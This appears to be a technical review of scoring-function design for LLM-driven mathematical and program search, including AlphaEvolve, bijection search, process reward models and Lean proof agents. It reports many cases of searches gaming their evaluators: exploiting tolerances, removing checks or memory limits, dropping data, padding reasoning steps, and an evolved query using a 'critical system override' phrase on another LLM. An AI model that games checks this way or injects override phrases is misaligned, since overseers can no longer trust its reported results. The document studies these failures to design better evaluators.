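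Eight points on a circle of diameter 1 are enough for this exploit. Four are at the top and four at the bottom, with neighbours in each group 0.00001 apart. They form a convex octagon because they all lie on the circle. From any vertex, the distances to the four points on the opposite side differ by less than a billionth. An evaluator with a tolerance of one billionth would accept this octagon as a counterexample, although no vertex has four others at exactly the same distance.

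Georgiev and colleagues changed the score to penalise bunching. They scale each polygon so that its largest distance is 1. For each vertex, the evaluator sorts the distances to all the other vertices, picks the four consecutive distances that are closest in value and measures how far they deviate from their mean. It then divides this deviation by the square of the shortest side.

Squaring the shortest side matters because the largest deviation is about 2.75δ² when neighbours in the octagon are a small distance δ apart. Dividing by the shortest side alone would leave about 2.75δ, which the search could still reduce towards zero by moving the points closer together. Dividing by the square leaves about 2.75 however small δ is, so moving the points closer brings no gain.

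The error formula as printed seems to be wrong. It takes the largest of the ratios between the mean and the four distances, which is 1 when the distances are equal, but the error should then be 0. Lower scores are meant to be better, yet a true counterexample with a shortest side of 0.1 would score 1/0.01 = 100, while a regular pentagon, which is far from a counterexample, would score about 3.4. Subtracting 1 from the ratio gives every true counterexample a score of 0. With the redesigned score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is the same distance from three others, which mathematicians already knew existed, but none in which every vertex is the same distance from four.

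The team also guarded against rounding errors in the touching-cylinders problem. If two axes are almost parallel, the points where they come closest can be extremely far away, and tiny errors in direction can change the computed distance. The evaluator therefore required all contacts to lie inside a cube of side length 100.

Tao recommends exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain its true value. Interval arithmetic can prove that two distances differ, but overlapping ranges do not prove that the distances are equal. A problem about exact equality therefore needs exact arithmetic or a separate proof.

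Exact arithmetic can also narrow the search. In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to place points and lines so that as many points as possible lie on the lines. Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, so the evaluator could check exactly whether each point lay on each line. AlphaEvolve readily found one of the main known constructions, a rectangular grid of points with lines through many of them. But some arrangements of points and lines cannot exist on a whole-number grid, so this search could never find them.

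### A wrong assumption about the values between graphs

Even when an evaluator measures every candidate correctly, the conclusion drawn from the measurements can be false. Georgiev and colleagues made this mistake on a problem that asks for the minimum triangle density of a large graph with a given edge density ρ. Edge density is the number of edges divided by the number of pairs of vertices, and triangle density is the number of triangles divided by the number of triples of vertices. Razborov had already found the exact minimum for every ρ, so the team could check AlphaEvolve's results against it.

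Each candidate was a set of 100 weighted graphs, and each graph gave one point with its edge density and triangle density as coordinates. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines. The loss was the area under these lines, since a lower curve means fewer triangles. AlphaEvolve soon found a candidate with a smaller area than the one under Razborov's curve, which would be impossible if the score were correct.

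The error was in the straight lines. Two graphs with densities on either side of ρ do not guarantee a graph on the line between them. The table shows this for an edge density of 7/12, halfway between 1/2 and 2/3:

| Edge density | Best graph | Minimum triangle density | Height of the line from 1/2 to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Two equal groups | 0 | 0 |
| 7/12 | Two groups with 45.1% of the vertices each, and one with 9.8% | 0.119 | 0.111 |
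| 2/3 | Three equal groups | 2/9, or 0.222 | 0.222 |

In all three graphs, two vertices are joined by an edge exactly when they are in different groups. The true minimum curve bulges above the line between 1/2 and 2/3, so the line gives a triangle density of 0.111, which is too low for any large graph with this edge density. Over the whole interval, the area under the line is about 5% too small. AlphaEvolve spaced its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible. The prompt did not describe the problem and asked only for 100 lists of real numbers.

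The repair uses two facts about graphs. Deleting edges never creates a triangle, so if a graph has edge density ρ and triangle density τ, the minimum triangle density is at most τ at every lower edge density. Adding an edge to a graph with n vertices creates at most n − 2 triangles. If the edge density rises by d, the graph gains about dn²/2 edges and at most dn³/2 triangles. A large graph has about n³/6 triples of vertices, so the triangle density rises by at most 3d.

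Each graph therefore gives an upper bound for all densities that is horizontal to the graph's left and has slope 3 to its right. A bound like this, which limits how fast a quantity can change, is called a *Lipschitz bound*. The new loss was the area under the lowest of these bounds at each density.

With only the graphs at 1/2 and 2/3, the bound at 7/12 is the smaller of 3 × 1/12 = 0.25 and 0.222. The search can lower it to 0.119 only by supplying a graph that achieves this value. The area can no longer fall below the true minimum, and AlphaEvolve's curve converged to Razborov's. The team noticed the original mistake because it knew the smallest possible area, and on an open problem it could have mistaken the result for a discovery.

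### A matching that explains nothing

Some scores measure what they are meant to measure but leave out part of what people want. A *bijection* pairs each object in one set with exactly one object in another. Mathematicians look for simple bijections because these can explain why two sets have the same size. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (Brown, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for such bijections using OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The problems involved Dyck paths, which consist of n steps north and n steps east and never cross below the diagonal. There are 14 such paths for n = 4.

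The evaluator ran each program on every object in the first set for a small n and averaged three numbers:

- the share of the second set that the program's outputs cover
- the share of outputs that are distinct
- the share of outputs that belong to the second set.

Every bijection scores 1 on all three, even an arbitrary one. There are about 87 billion ways to pair 14 objects with 14 others, and without further conditions they all score 1. Some of the evolved programs listed all the objects in both sets and paired them in order. Such a program is a correct bijection whenever the sets are equally large, but it does not explain why they are.

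Brown and colleagues told the LLMs not to generate the full sets, and told another LLM to check each program for cheating and give the listing trick a score of 0. This stopped the trick, but another one appeared in their hardest problem, which is open. The problem is to find a bijection from Dyck paths to Dyck paths that exchanges two numbers, the area and the bounce of a path. One program computed the area of the given path, then ran a breadth-first search, which tries possibilities level by level, until it found a path whose bounce had that value. It received a near-perfect score. The starting program, from published work, had covered only 8 of the 14 paths, so judged by score alone, the new program looked like major progress on an open question. Brown and colleagues write that a mathematician would immediately disqualify it, because it is a search and offers no structural insight.

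A time limit at larger sizes might stop both tricks, since there are about 9.7 million Dyck paths for n = 15. Brown and colleagues did not test such a limit, and it would still allow a rule that is fast but arbitrary.

Brown and colleagues asked an LLM judge to score whether a program was simple and revealed a structural correspondence, but the judge was too inconsistent. Repeated evaluations of the same program by the same model produced scores spanning the entire range. When the judge's score had a low weight, programs that didn't meet the criteria were penalized too little, and when it had a high weight, scores that were high by chance misdirected the search. Brown and colleagues recommend using LLMs as filters to remove cheating programs and having an expert regularly inspect the best programs.

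An LLM in the evaluator can also be exploited. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable queries to cheap LLMs among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve found. They let AlphaEvolve write code that called other LLMs to solve logic puzzles. A reader commenting on Tao's blog post quoted one of the resulting questions, which included the phrase "critical system override" and an order for the other LLM to tell the truth. According to the reader, the question earned a perfect score.

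The bijection score also gave the search little guidance. In one run, 73 programs produced 26 different maps, but the share of the second set they covered took only 10 different values. A map that sends three objects to the same target misses two targets, and so does a map that sends two objects to one target and two others to another. Both cover 12 of 14 targets and get the same score, even if one is much easier to repair.

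OpenEvolve found a known bijection in the easiest problem after 60 iterations. In another problem, it had to match Dyck paths with orderings of the numbers 1 to n in which no three numbers appear in decreasing order. Its best program produced 13 of the 14 orderings for n = 4, missing one because it reached only orderings that also avoid a second pattern. For n = 5, only 34 of the 42 orderings avoid both patterns, so the share falls from 93% to 81%.

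### Results that hold only at the tested sizes

The sum-product problem has the same weakness on a larger scale. AlphaEvolve's sets beat the known exponent of 3/2 only because they were small, which the team discovered by analysing how the program built them.

The program starts with Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. It keeps those for which a² + b² is below a fixed limit and has only small prime factors, typically none above 13 or 17. Both conditions help:

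- The numbers lie in a disc, so their sums lie in a disc of twice the radius, which limits how many sums there can be.
- If a² + b² has only small prime factors for two of the numbers, it also does for their product. Few numbers have this property, so there are relatively few products.

The program then replaces i with a whole number whose square is −1 modulo p. Such a number exists if p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, for example, 5 works because 5² + 1 = 26 is divisible by 13.

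Deep Think analysed the program, and the mathematicians then recognised a relative of an older construction by Erdős and Szemerédi. That construction's exponent approaches 2 as the sets grow, which is worse than 3/2, but very slowly. Minor features of the Gaussian integers also helped at small sizes, such as having four units (1, −1, i and −i) instead of two. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that numerical improvements call for caution wherever theory predicts such slow convergence.

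The team could make this check because it had evolved a readable program that worked for many primes. Search mode would have produced a list of numbers for each prime, and the pattern would have been harder to recognise.

### A surprising score that was correct

A surprising score can also mean that the people who set the problem were wrong. This happened in the problem about the zeros and critical points of polynomials, known as the de Bruin–Sharma problem, where the surviving region of coefficients stayed larger than the team expected. The problem asks for which non-negative α and β the inequality

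Σ|ξ|⁴ ≤ α Σ|z|⁴ + β (Σ|z|²)²

holds for every polynomial of degree n whose zeros z sum to zero, where ξ stands for its critical points.

The case n = 5 shows the oversight. If all the zeros are real, the left side equals 0.2 Σz⁴ + 0.08 (Σz²)². With β = 0, the inequality therefore requires

α ≥ 0.2 + 0.08 × (Σz²)²/Σz⁴.

For any five numbers, the last fraction is at most 5, so α = 0.6 is always enough. The fraction reaches 5 only if all five zeros are equally far from 0, and five real numbers of equal nonzero size cannot sum to zero. The team had therefore been wrong to assume that no smaller α would do. AlphaEvolve's polynomials had zeros in the proportions 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3, which sum to zero. For these, the fraction is 900/210, or about 4.29, which gives α ≥ 0.543.

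The same thing happened with α = 0. The team expected a minimum β of 0.28, which would require a polynomial with only one nonzero zero. That is impossible when the zeros must sum to zero. The zeros 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4 give 0.21. For even n, AlphaEvolve confirmed the expected minimum for α, because half the zeros can be 1 and the other half −1.

These polynomials proved only that α and β could not be smaller than the new values. Tang later used a method based on interpolation to prove that the new values are also sufficient. *Sharp Schoenberg type inequalities and the de Bruin–Sharma problem* (2025) uses an approach of this kind and extends earlier results for isolated exponents, such as 1, 2, 4 and 6, to a continuous range.

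## Controlled comparisons of scoring functions

Few published experiments on LLM-driven search change only the scoring function. Most of those that come close change something related to the score, such as the reward that trains the LLM or the feedback in the prompt. The clearest evidence about the score itself predates LLM search and comes from experiments with a simulated robot in a maze.

### Novelty search

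In the 2011 maze experiment, an evolutionary algorithm produced small neural networks that steered a robot. The usual score measured how close the robot was to the goal when its time ran out. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, which made this score deceptive. The researchers compared this score with *novelty search*, which ignores the goal and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new.

A robot's novelty score is the average distance from its final position to the k nearest final positions of other robots, including an archive of earlier robots that were novel at the time. If many robots have already stopped in a dead end, the next one to stop there scores close to zero. The goal is used only to decide when to end the search.

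On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs. Searching with the distance score succeeded in 3 of 40, about the same as choosing parents at random, which succeeded in 4 of 40. On the easier maze, both novelty search and the distance score succeeded in every run, but the distance score needed about three times as many evaluations.

The algorithm was the same under both scores and the gap is far too large for chance, so the score caused the difference. But the researchers had designed the mazes to be deceptive. Novelty also depended only on a robot's final position on the map, so the robots soon ran out of new places to stop. In a search over strings of 30 bits where every string counts as new behaviour, novelty search would amount to listing all 2^30 strings. Anyone who uses it in mathematics therefore has to decide which differences count. For graphs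 on 20 vertices, the behaviour could be the numbers of edges and triangles, which gives at most about 218,000 combinations, compared with 2^190 graphs.

### Advice and measurements from systems research

Users of LLM-driven search often hear that a score should be smooth, but there is much less evidence for this advice than for the maze result. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve (OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve) on ten problems in computer systems, such as scheduling cloud jobs and balancing load across processors. They ran each system with two LLMs, using 100 iterations per run and three runs per setting. Their experiments support some of the paper's recommendations better than others.

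| Recommendation | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|
| Use smooth scores, and penalise invalid programs instead of giving them zero | No comparison of scores. In two runs, repairing a failed program improved the result |
| Use deterministic scores | On a noisy network simulator, GEPA rejected 89–97% of proposals. No comparison with the noise removed |
| Give moderately detailed feedback | Cost reduction of 7.7% with only the total cost, 13.0% with the five worst cases, 10.2% with every case |
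| Test on diverse cases | One search with 3% of the training cases and one with all of them |
| Prefer small edits to full-file rewrites | Two exploits under full rewrites, described without counts |

One of the repaired programs had hit a 600-second time limit. After the repair, it ran in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of its run. This is a reason to keep failed code, but it does not show that a penalty guides the search better than a score of zero, because a system with a hard gate could also keep and repair such a program.

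The feedback experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison, but it changed what the LLM read and kept the score the same. Audrey Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting. They don't report the spread for the three figures, so the difference between moderate and detailed feedback could be noise.

Their experiment on test cases did change the score, because the score is an average over those cases. The main text concludes that a narrow set of cases made the evolved policy worse on unseen workloads. The appendix with the results is less definite, describing the cost-saving curves from 3% and 100% of the training cases as similar in shape, with the same ranking of methods.

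The two exploits under full rewrites show how the size of an edit can matter. In a task about placing models on processors, the LLM deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the program caught the error and carried on without a limit. In a task about sending data between clouds, the program cut the cost by 90% by leaving out part of the data. Small edits confined to a marked block could not have reached the memory limit. That is a good reason to restrict edits, but showing that full rewrites make exploits more frequent would require counting exploits under both settings.

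In another case, the task was to improve a team of LLM agents that write software, and the score was 1/(1 + number of coordination failures). The team's success rate on a programming benchmark served as a separate check. The starting team's success rate was 40%. Two searches that could change only prompts, roles and communication raised it to 47% and 53%. A third search, which could also add or remove agents, removed the agent that checked the work. This eliminated all the checking failures that would have lowered the score, but the success rate fell to 30%.

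### Rewards that train the model during a search

FunSearch leaves the LLM unchanged. Some newer systems use *test-time training*, which trains the LLM during the search with a reward computed from each candidate's score. ThetaEvolve does this by combining program search with reinforcement learning, and TTT-Discover uses a training objective that strongly favours the highest rewards.

Exponential weighting is one way to favour rare good results. Suppose four candidates score 1, 1, 1 and 3. The best gets 50% of the weight if weights are proportional to the scores, and 71% if they are proportional to e raised to the score. The ranking is the same, but a training method that uses the size of the reward learns more from the rare good result.

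Yuan, Zhou and Tang (2026), in *From Search to Signal*, compared six ways of training one LLM, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, inside the same evolutionary search. The rules for scoring programs and choosing parents did not change. After each prompt, the LLM wrote four answers, and the training step reinforced those with a reward above the group's average. The conditions were:

- *Frozen*: no training.
- *Native*: the reward of CALM, the system they built on, which compares a program with the best parent in its prompt.
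- *Validity-only*: a reward for any program that runs and returns a finite score.
- *Factorized*: a reward for validity plus a scaled difference from the parent.
- *Tail-weighted*: exponential weighting adapted from TTT-Discover.
- *Search-value credit* (SVC), their own proposal.

SVC rewards a program according to how useful it is likely to be to the later search. The reward is zero unless the search adds the program to its collection, which requires a score that no program there already has. The reward then depends on how often the search would pick the program as a parent. Excluding one further term, the best program in a full pool of ten receives 0.43 and the tenth-best receives 0.04. That term gives some credit to programs outside the top ten whose ideas are described in different words, because the search sometimes picks a second parent on that basis.

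The tasks were the travelling salesman problem, vehicle routing, packing items into bins as they arrive, and orienteering, where a route of limited length has to collect as many points as possible. Each condition had seven runs per task, with 2,000 answers per run, for a total of 168 runs. The table gives the mean final result and the standard deviation over the seven runs.

| Training reward | Salesman: tour length (lower is better) | Vehicle routing: cost (lower is better) | Bin packing: gap in % (lower is better) | Orienteering: points (higher is better) |
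|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVC | 6.193 ± 0.023 | 8.92 ± 0.16 | 0.97 ± 0.16 | 14.79 ± 0.17 |
| Tail-weighted | 6.216 ± 0.011 | 9.01 ± 0.13 | 1.00 ± 0.05 | 14.79 ± 0.26 |
| Frozen | 6.222 ± 0.015 | 9.14 ± 0.37 | 1.38 ± 0.51 | 14.84 ± 0.05 |
| Native | 6.216 ± 0.021 | 9.17 ± 0.18 | 1.22 ± 0.43 | 14.80 ± 0.06 |
| Validity-only | 6.215 ± 0.011 | 9.09 ± 0.20 | 1.25 ± 0.40 | 14.80 ± 0.20 |
| Factorized | 6.225 ± 0.007 | 9.30 ± 0.28 | 1.52 ± 0.45 | 14.69 ± 0.21 |

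SVC has the best mean on three tasks, but the margins are small. Of the 20 differences between SVC and another condition, 5 have a 95% interval that excludes zero, and 3 of those 5 are against Factorized, the weakest condition. All four intervals against Tail-weighted include zero. The untrained model did best on orienteering. Tail-weighted is a local adaptation of TTT-Discover's reward inside CALM, so these results do not settle how well the original reward works.

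A smaller experiment on the travelling salesman problem compares a yes-or-no reward with a graded one. When every program that entered the collection earned the same reward, the mean tour length was 6.218, hardly better than the untrained model's 6.222. With the graded reward, the mean was 6.193. The graded reward did better in six of seven paired runs, and the average improvement was 0.39%, with an interval from 0.02% to 0.76%. Adding a penalty for invalid programs to the graded reward worsened the mean to 6.213. Yuan and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because they had used results on this task to choose their formula.

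If all four answers to a prompt earn the same reward, none is above average, so the task reward gives the LLM no training signal. To find out whether this explained their results, Yuan and colleagues applied several rewards to the same recorded answers and counted the groups without a signal. On the travelling salesman problem, the share was 47% under the yes-or-no reward and 7% under SVC. Without its term for different ideas, SVC gave no signal in 50% of groups but still reached a tour length of 6.205, better than the yes-or-no reward. The share of groups without a signal therefore cannot fully explain the results.

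Which reward looks best also depends on the measure. Given identical prompts on the travelling salesman problem, the models trained with Tail-weighted beat the best parent in 12.6% of their answers, compared with 8.7% for SVC and 2.9% for Native. The Native models wrote the most valid programs, 96% compared with 81% for SVC, but 85% of their valid programs only tied with the best parent. On orienteering with 200 locations instead of the 50 used in the search, SVC's programs averaged the fewest points of any condition, 50.4 compared with 55.5 for Tail-weighted.

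### Adding up credit for each step

Research on mathematical reasoning has also tested how to combine many partial scores into one. A *process reward model* is a neural network that scores each step of a written solution. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is the sum of its own reward and all later ones. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a method based on the lowest reward. The paper gives an example from training of an incorrect nine-step solution, in which the first three steps only plan the work and the other six carry it out.

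| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit by sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit based on the minimum | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

When the step rewards are summed, training makes the three planning steps more likely and all the others less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which had positive rewards. The planning steps alone would total 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt, so the model can score higher by planning without solving anything. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the general fault as letting a few high-reward steps make up for wrong ones. The number of steps is also unlimited, so the total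 partial credit can exceed any fixed reward for a correct answer.

The last row of the table comes from a smooth version of the minimum. It replaces each reward rᵢ with

rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and then adds up the results as before. Low rewards get more weight, and as T approaches zero only the worst step counts. The example uses T = 1. Every step now becomes less likely, with the largest reduction at step 5, the first wrong one.

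Jie Cheng and colleagues trained three LLMs of the Qwen2.5 family. With the sum, training collapsed almost at once. With the minimum, the models reached about the same accuracy as models trained only on whether the final answer was correct, in 30% as many training steps. The best model was trained with the minimum plus final-answer checks on a tenth of the problems. It scored 82.5% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, and averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks. Each AMC23 problem is worth 2.5 points, so small differences on that benchmark mean little.

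Using the minimum step reward also has a weakness, because leaving out a step can never lower it. In the example, the three planning steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, while the full attempt has −0.70. The paper lists answers with one step or no steps among the observed exploits. Clipping, which caps each step's reward, has the same weakness. With a cap at zero, the full attempt would total −1.77 and the planning steps alone would total 0. Both methods remove the gain from padding, but they need to be combined with a separate reward for finishing the solution.

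A check of the final answer can do this. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, lists Posterior-GRPO, a code-writing method that combines credit for individual steps with a gate based on running the program. But such checks can also fail. Jie Cheng and colleagues found that long, highly repetitive answers that passed the check could ruin a model within five updates.

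*CAPO* (2025) argues that any separate reward model is prone to exploitation. It proposes asking an LLM to mark all the wrong steps in one pass, then penalising only those steps in training. This avoids rewarding extra steps that look correct, but still relies on the LLM's judgement of which steps are wrong.

The same choice arises in an evaluator for AlphaEvolve that combines the results of many tests. With a sum, a program can make up for failing one test by doing very well on others. A minimum prevents this but creates plateaus. If a program's results on three tests go from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the minimum stays at 0.2, so the search can't select for the improvement. A smooth minimum would rise. The experiments on reasoning do not show how well this would work in a search over programs, because they changed how an LLM learned, not which candidates survived.

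### Whether a model gives the same score twice

An LLM evaluator may score the same candidate differently each time, as Brown and colleagues found with their judge of bijections. Yu, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization*, measured this inconsistency in a system that turns written descriptions of optimisation problems into programs. The system searches a tree of plans, and an LLM scores each finished program from −1 to 10 after reading the program's output. The average score of a branch helps decide which branch to explore next.

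GPT-5 scored 30 fixed programs with their outputs, 15 optimal and 15 not, five times each. The optimal programs received 10 every time. The scores of the others varied, with an average standard deviation of 0.54, and one program's scores differed by as much as 6.2 points. The rank correlation between two rounds of scoring averaged 0.924 and ranged from 0.862 to 0.976, where 1 means an identical order. Half of the programs always scored 10, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

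Repeatable scores can still be wrong. Four of the 15 suboptimal programs scored 10 in all five rounds, although their numerical answers did not match the reference solution. Averaging several scores for a branch during the search reduces random errors but does not remove an error that recurs every time.

One published figure understates this problem. Yu and colleagues report that the optimal program scored strictly higher in 80.0% to 86.7% of the 225 pairs of one optimal and one suboptimal program. But four of the 15 suboptimal programs always tied with the optimal program at 10, so the share cannot exceed 11 in 15, or 73%. The published range fits if each tie was counted as half a win, in which case the optimal program scored strictly higher in 60% to 73% of pairs.

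The conditions also favoured the judge, which had access to the program's output and the reference solution, and every program in the sample ran. Open problems have no reference solution, and the judge in the bijection project had to assess simplicity and insight, for which no reference exists.

### What a decisive comparison would need

None of these recent experiments compares a sparse score, partial credit, a penalty and a hard gate as the rule for choosing parents in an LLM-driven search. Such an experiment would need a problem with a known solution, so that people could judge every run by the same independent test. The problem of the seven touching cylinders would suit this, with the count of touching pairs and the squared distance error as two of the scores. An LLM may have memorized the published solution, so the experiment would also need unpublished variants of the problem.

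The design would have these features:

1. The LLM, the prompt, the starting program, the budget and the method of choosing parents stay the same for every score.
2. The outcome is the share of runs that solve the problem and the number of evaluations they take, because the scores themselves are on different scales.
3. People check the best candidates of every run for exploits and count them.
4. Some runs choose parents by one score and show the LLM another, to separate the two uses of the score.

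The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If a search solves the problem in 30% of runs with one score and 60% with another, about 40 runs with each score give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The maze experiment had that many. Distinguishing 40% from 50% would take nearly 400 runs with each score.

Three runs per condition are far too few to detect a difference between scoring functions unless it is very large. In the cloud data-transfer task, three runs of OpenEvolve with GPT-5 had a mean cost of 927 and a standard deviation of 171. With three runs per scoring function and the same spread, the means would have to differ by about 390, or 42%, before a 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

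A controlled comparison can be affordable. Most of the searches by Audrey Cheng and colleagues cost at most $15 each, so running 40 searches with each of four scoring functions would cost about $2,400 on a problem of similar size.

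## Proof search, where the checker answers only yes or no

A proof is either complete and correct or it is not, so its natural score is solved or not solved. The FunSearch paper considered theorem proving out of scope for this reason. Program search lacks a comparison of scores, but proof search now has something close to one. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) tested four agents with the same main LLM on the same nine problems. Two of the agents ranked unfinished proofs by how promising they looked, and the other two did not.

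### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code that a compiler can check. A proof is a series of steps called *tactics*. The compiler keeps a list of *goals*, the statements that still need a proof, and updates it after each tactic. A proof that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even can run as follows:

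1. At the start, the only goal is that a + b is even.
2. Two tactics use the assumptions to write a as r + r and b as s + s.
3. The next tactic proposes r + s as half of the sum. The goal becomes (r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s).
4. An arithmetic tactic proves this equation. No goals remain, so Lean accepts the proof.

Lean also has a placeholder called "sorry", which closes any goal without proving it. A file with this placeholder still compiles, so a mathematician or an LLM can first write an outline of a proof, called a *proof sketch*, and fill the gaps later. Only a proof without placeholders counts, so the checker's verdict is a Needle score: a sketch with one trivial gap gets the same result as a file that contains only the placeholder.

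Lean's answer is hard to exploit because Lean checks every step exactly, unlike the numerical evaluators that AlphaEvolve exploited. A search could still pass the check without proving the original theorem, either by changing the theorem or by adding an axiom that assumes it. AlphaProof Nexus, the system behind the four agents, therefore lets the LLM edit only marked parts of the file. A separate program, SafeVerify, then compares the finished proof with the original theorem and rejects any axiom not on the permitted list.

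### Ways to add direction

When a tactic fails, Lean reports where and why. This message does not rank candidates, but the LLM can read it before the next edit and may propose better changes as a result. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) compares two simple loops that both pass Lean's messages to the LLM. In AxProverBase, the LLM rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback. In the paper's own system, also called h1, the LLM makes small edits to one file and sees the result of each. With the same LLM and a limit of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 university competition problems and h1 solved 69. The loops also differ in other ways, such as how often the LLM can search Lean's library, but the result fits the earlier argument that credit for a correct part helps only if the next attempt keeps that part.

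Solved subgoals give the search more direction. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned by reinforcement learning to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean, can work on each gap in a proof sketch separately and return a proof, a disproof or a failure. In an example from Tsoukalas and colleagues, AlphaProof proved three of the four lemmas in a sketch. The LLM then split the fourth into three smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof proved those too. A disproof also helps, because it shows that the plan cannot work.

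However, the number of open gaps would be a poor score. Splitting one hard gap into three easier ones is often progress, but it raises the count. A sketch whose only gap restates the whole theorem would appear nearly finished.

AlphaProof, like AlphaTensor, penalizes each step. Suppose each tactic loses one point and an attempt stops after 50 tactics. A proof with 12 tactics scores −12 and one with 20 scores −20, but every unfinished attempt scores −50. The penalty alone ranks finished proofs by length and leaves all the failures tied. The penalty can guide a search once a neural network has learned from finished proofs to predict how much of it remains. A partial proof with about 4 predicted steps to go then ranks above one with 15.

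*TREETHINK* (Akbudak, Ulusan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that collects eight ways of scoring partial proofs. The library runs a tree search in which an LLM proposes several next steps for a partial proof and the score determines which branch to extend.

| Score | What earns a high value |
|---|---|
| Log-probability | A latest step that the LLM considers likely |
| Length-normalised log-probability | Likely steps along the whole path, with a correction for length |
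| Proof-level reward model | A whole partial proof that looks promising to a trained network |
| State-level reward model | A latest step that looks sensible on its own |
| Judge | A good mark from an LLM that sees the current goals, the tactic and the solved goals |
| Tournament | Winning pairwise comparisons judged by an LLM |
| Novelty bonus | A proof state that the search has not seen before |
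| Proof assistant's check | A step that runs without an error (yes or no) |

The length correction matters because log-probabilities are negative, so every extra step lowers their sum. A path of three steps at −1 each totals −3, and a path of eight steps at −0.6 each totals −4.8. Ranking by the plain sum puts the shorter path higher, although its steps are less likely. The library divides the sum by L^α, where L is the number of steps. With α = 1, the values become −1 and −0.6, so the longer path scores higher.

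Both probability scores favour familiar steps, which could hinder the search on an open problem where the decisive step is unusual. The novelty bonus identifies known states only by exact match, so an irrelevant extra fact could make an old state count as new.

Akbudak and colleagues tested their library on miniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems. In Lean, a single attempt solved 49.4% of the problems, and two kinds of tree search solved 54.9% and 57.4%. But the tree searches could extend up to 512 partial proofs per problem, so the gain could come from the extra attempts. The results also do not show which of the eight scores works best, because both searches used the length-normalised score.

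### The four agents of AlphaProof Nexus

The basic agent in AlphaProof Nexus works in episodes. In each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, and Lean compiles it after every edit and returns any errors. If gaps remain at the end, the LLM writes the lessons of the episode into the file as a comment, and the next episode starts from there. If the file fails validation, the agent goes back to the previous version. The other agents add AlphaProof, an evolutionary search, or both:

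| Agent | AlphaProof fills gaps | Shared sketches, ranked by LLMs | Attempts per problem in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | No | 100, each with one copy of the prover |
| Basic with AlphaProof | Yes | No | 100, each with one copy |
| Evolutionary | No | Yes | 10, each with ten copies |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 10, each with ten copies |

In the evolutionary and full agents, the provers add their sketches to a shared database and pick new starting points from it. Lean cannot rank unfinished sketches, so a cheaper LLM, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares them seven at a time. It judges how clear each sketch's strategy is, how plausible the remaining goals are and how new the approach is. It is instructed to prefer a sketch with routine gaps to one that leaves out the central idea.

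A statistical model turns these rankings into a strength λ for each sketch. The chance that one sketch ranks above another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. As in chess, the agent expresses strength as an Elo rating:

Elo = 1200 + 400 log₁₀ λ.

A sketch rated 400 points above another should win about 91% of their comparisons. A lead of 40 points gives only 56%.

The agent keeps the 64 sketches with the highest ratings as possible parents and rescales their ratings to a value q between 0 and 1. It then picks the sketch with the highest value of

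q + 0.2 × √(total picks) / (picks of this sketch + 1).

After 100 picks, an untried sketch gets a bonus of 2, and one that provers have picked nine times gets 0.2. The lowest-rated of the 64 sketches would then score 2.0 if untried, while the top-rated one would score 1.2 after nine picks. The ratings decide which sketches remain candidates, but the bonus leads the search to try lower-rated ones too.

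This division of labour, with a graded score to choose parents and a hard gate to decide what counts as a result, could reconcile Google Cloud's two recommendations. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches on a sample of the problems where the full agent had failed. Many put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that slightly reworded the theorem, and the prover kept doing this even when told not to. Others relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. These sketches exploited the rating, and only Lean's requirement of a complete proof kept them out of the results.

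The full agent attempted all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had formalised in a public collection by early February 2026, with a limit of 3,000 episodes per problem. It solved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. These include two parts each of problems 12 and 741, and variants of problems 26 and 138. Both parts of problem 12 had been open since 1970. One part is to find an infinite set in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones, and which contains at least a constant times √N of the numbers up to N, for every large N. The agent built the set from widely spaced blocks.

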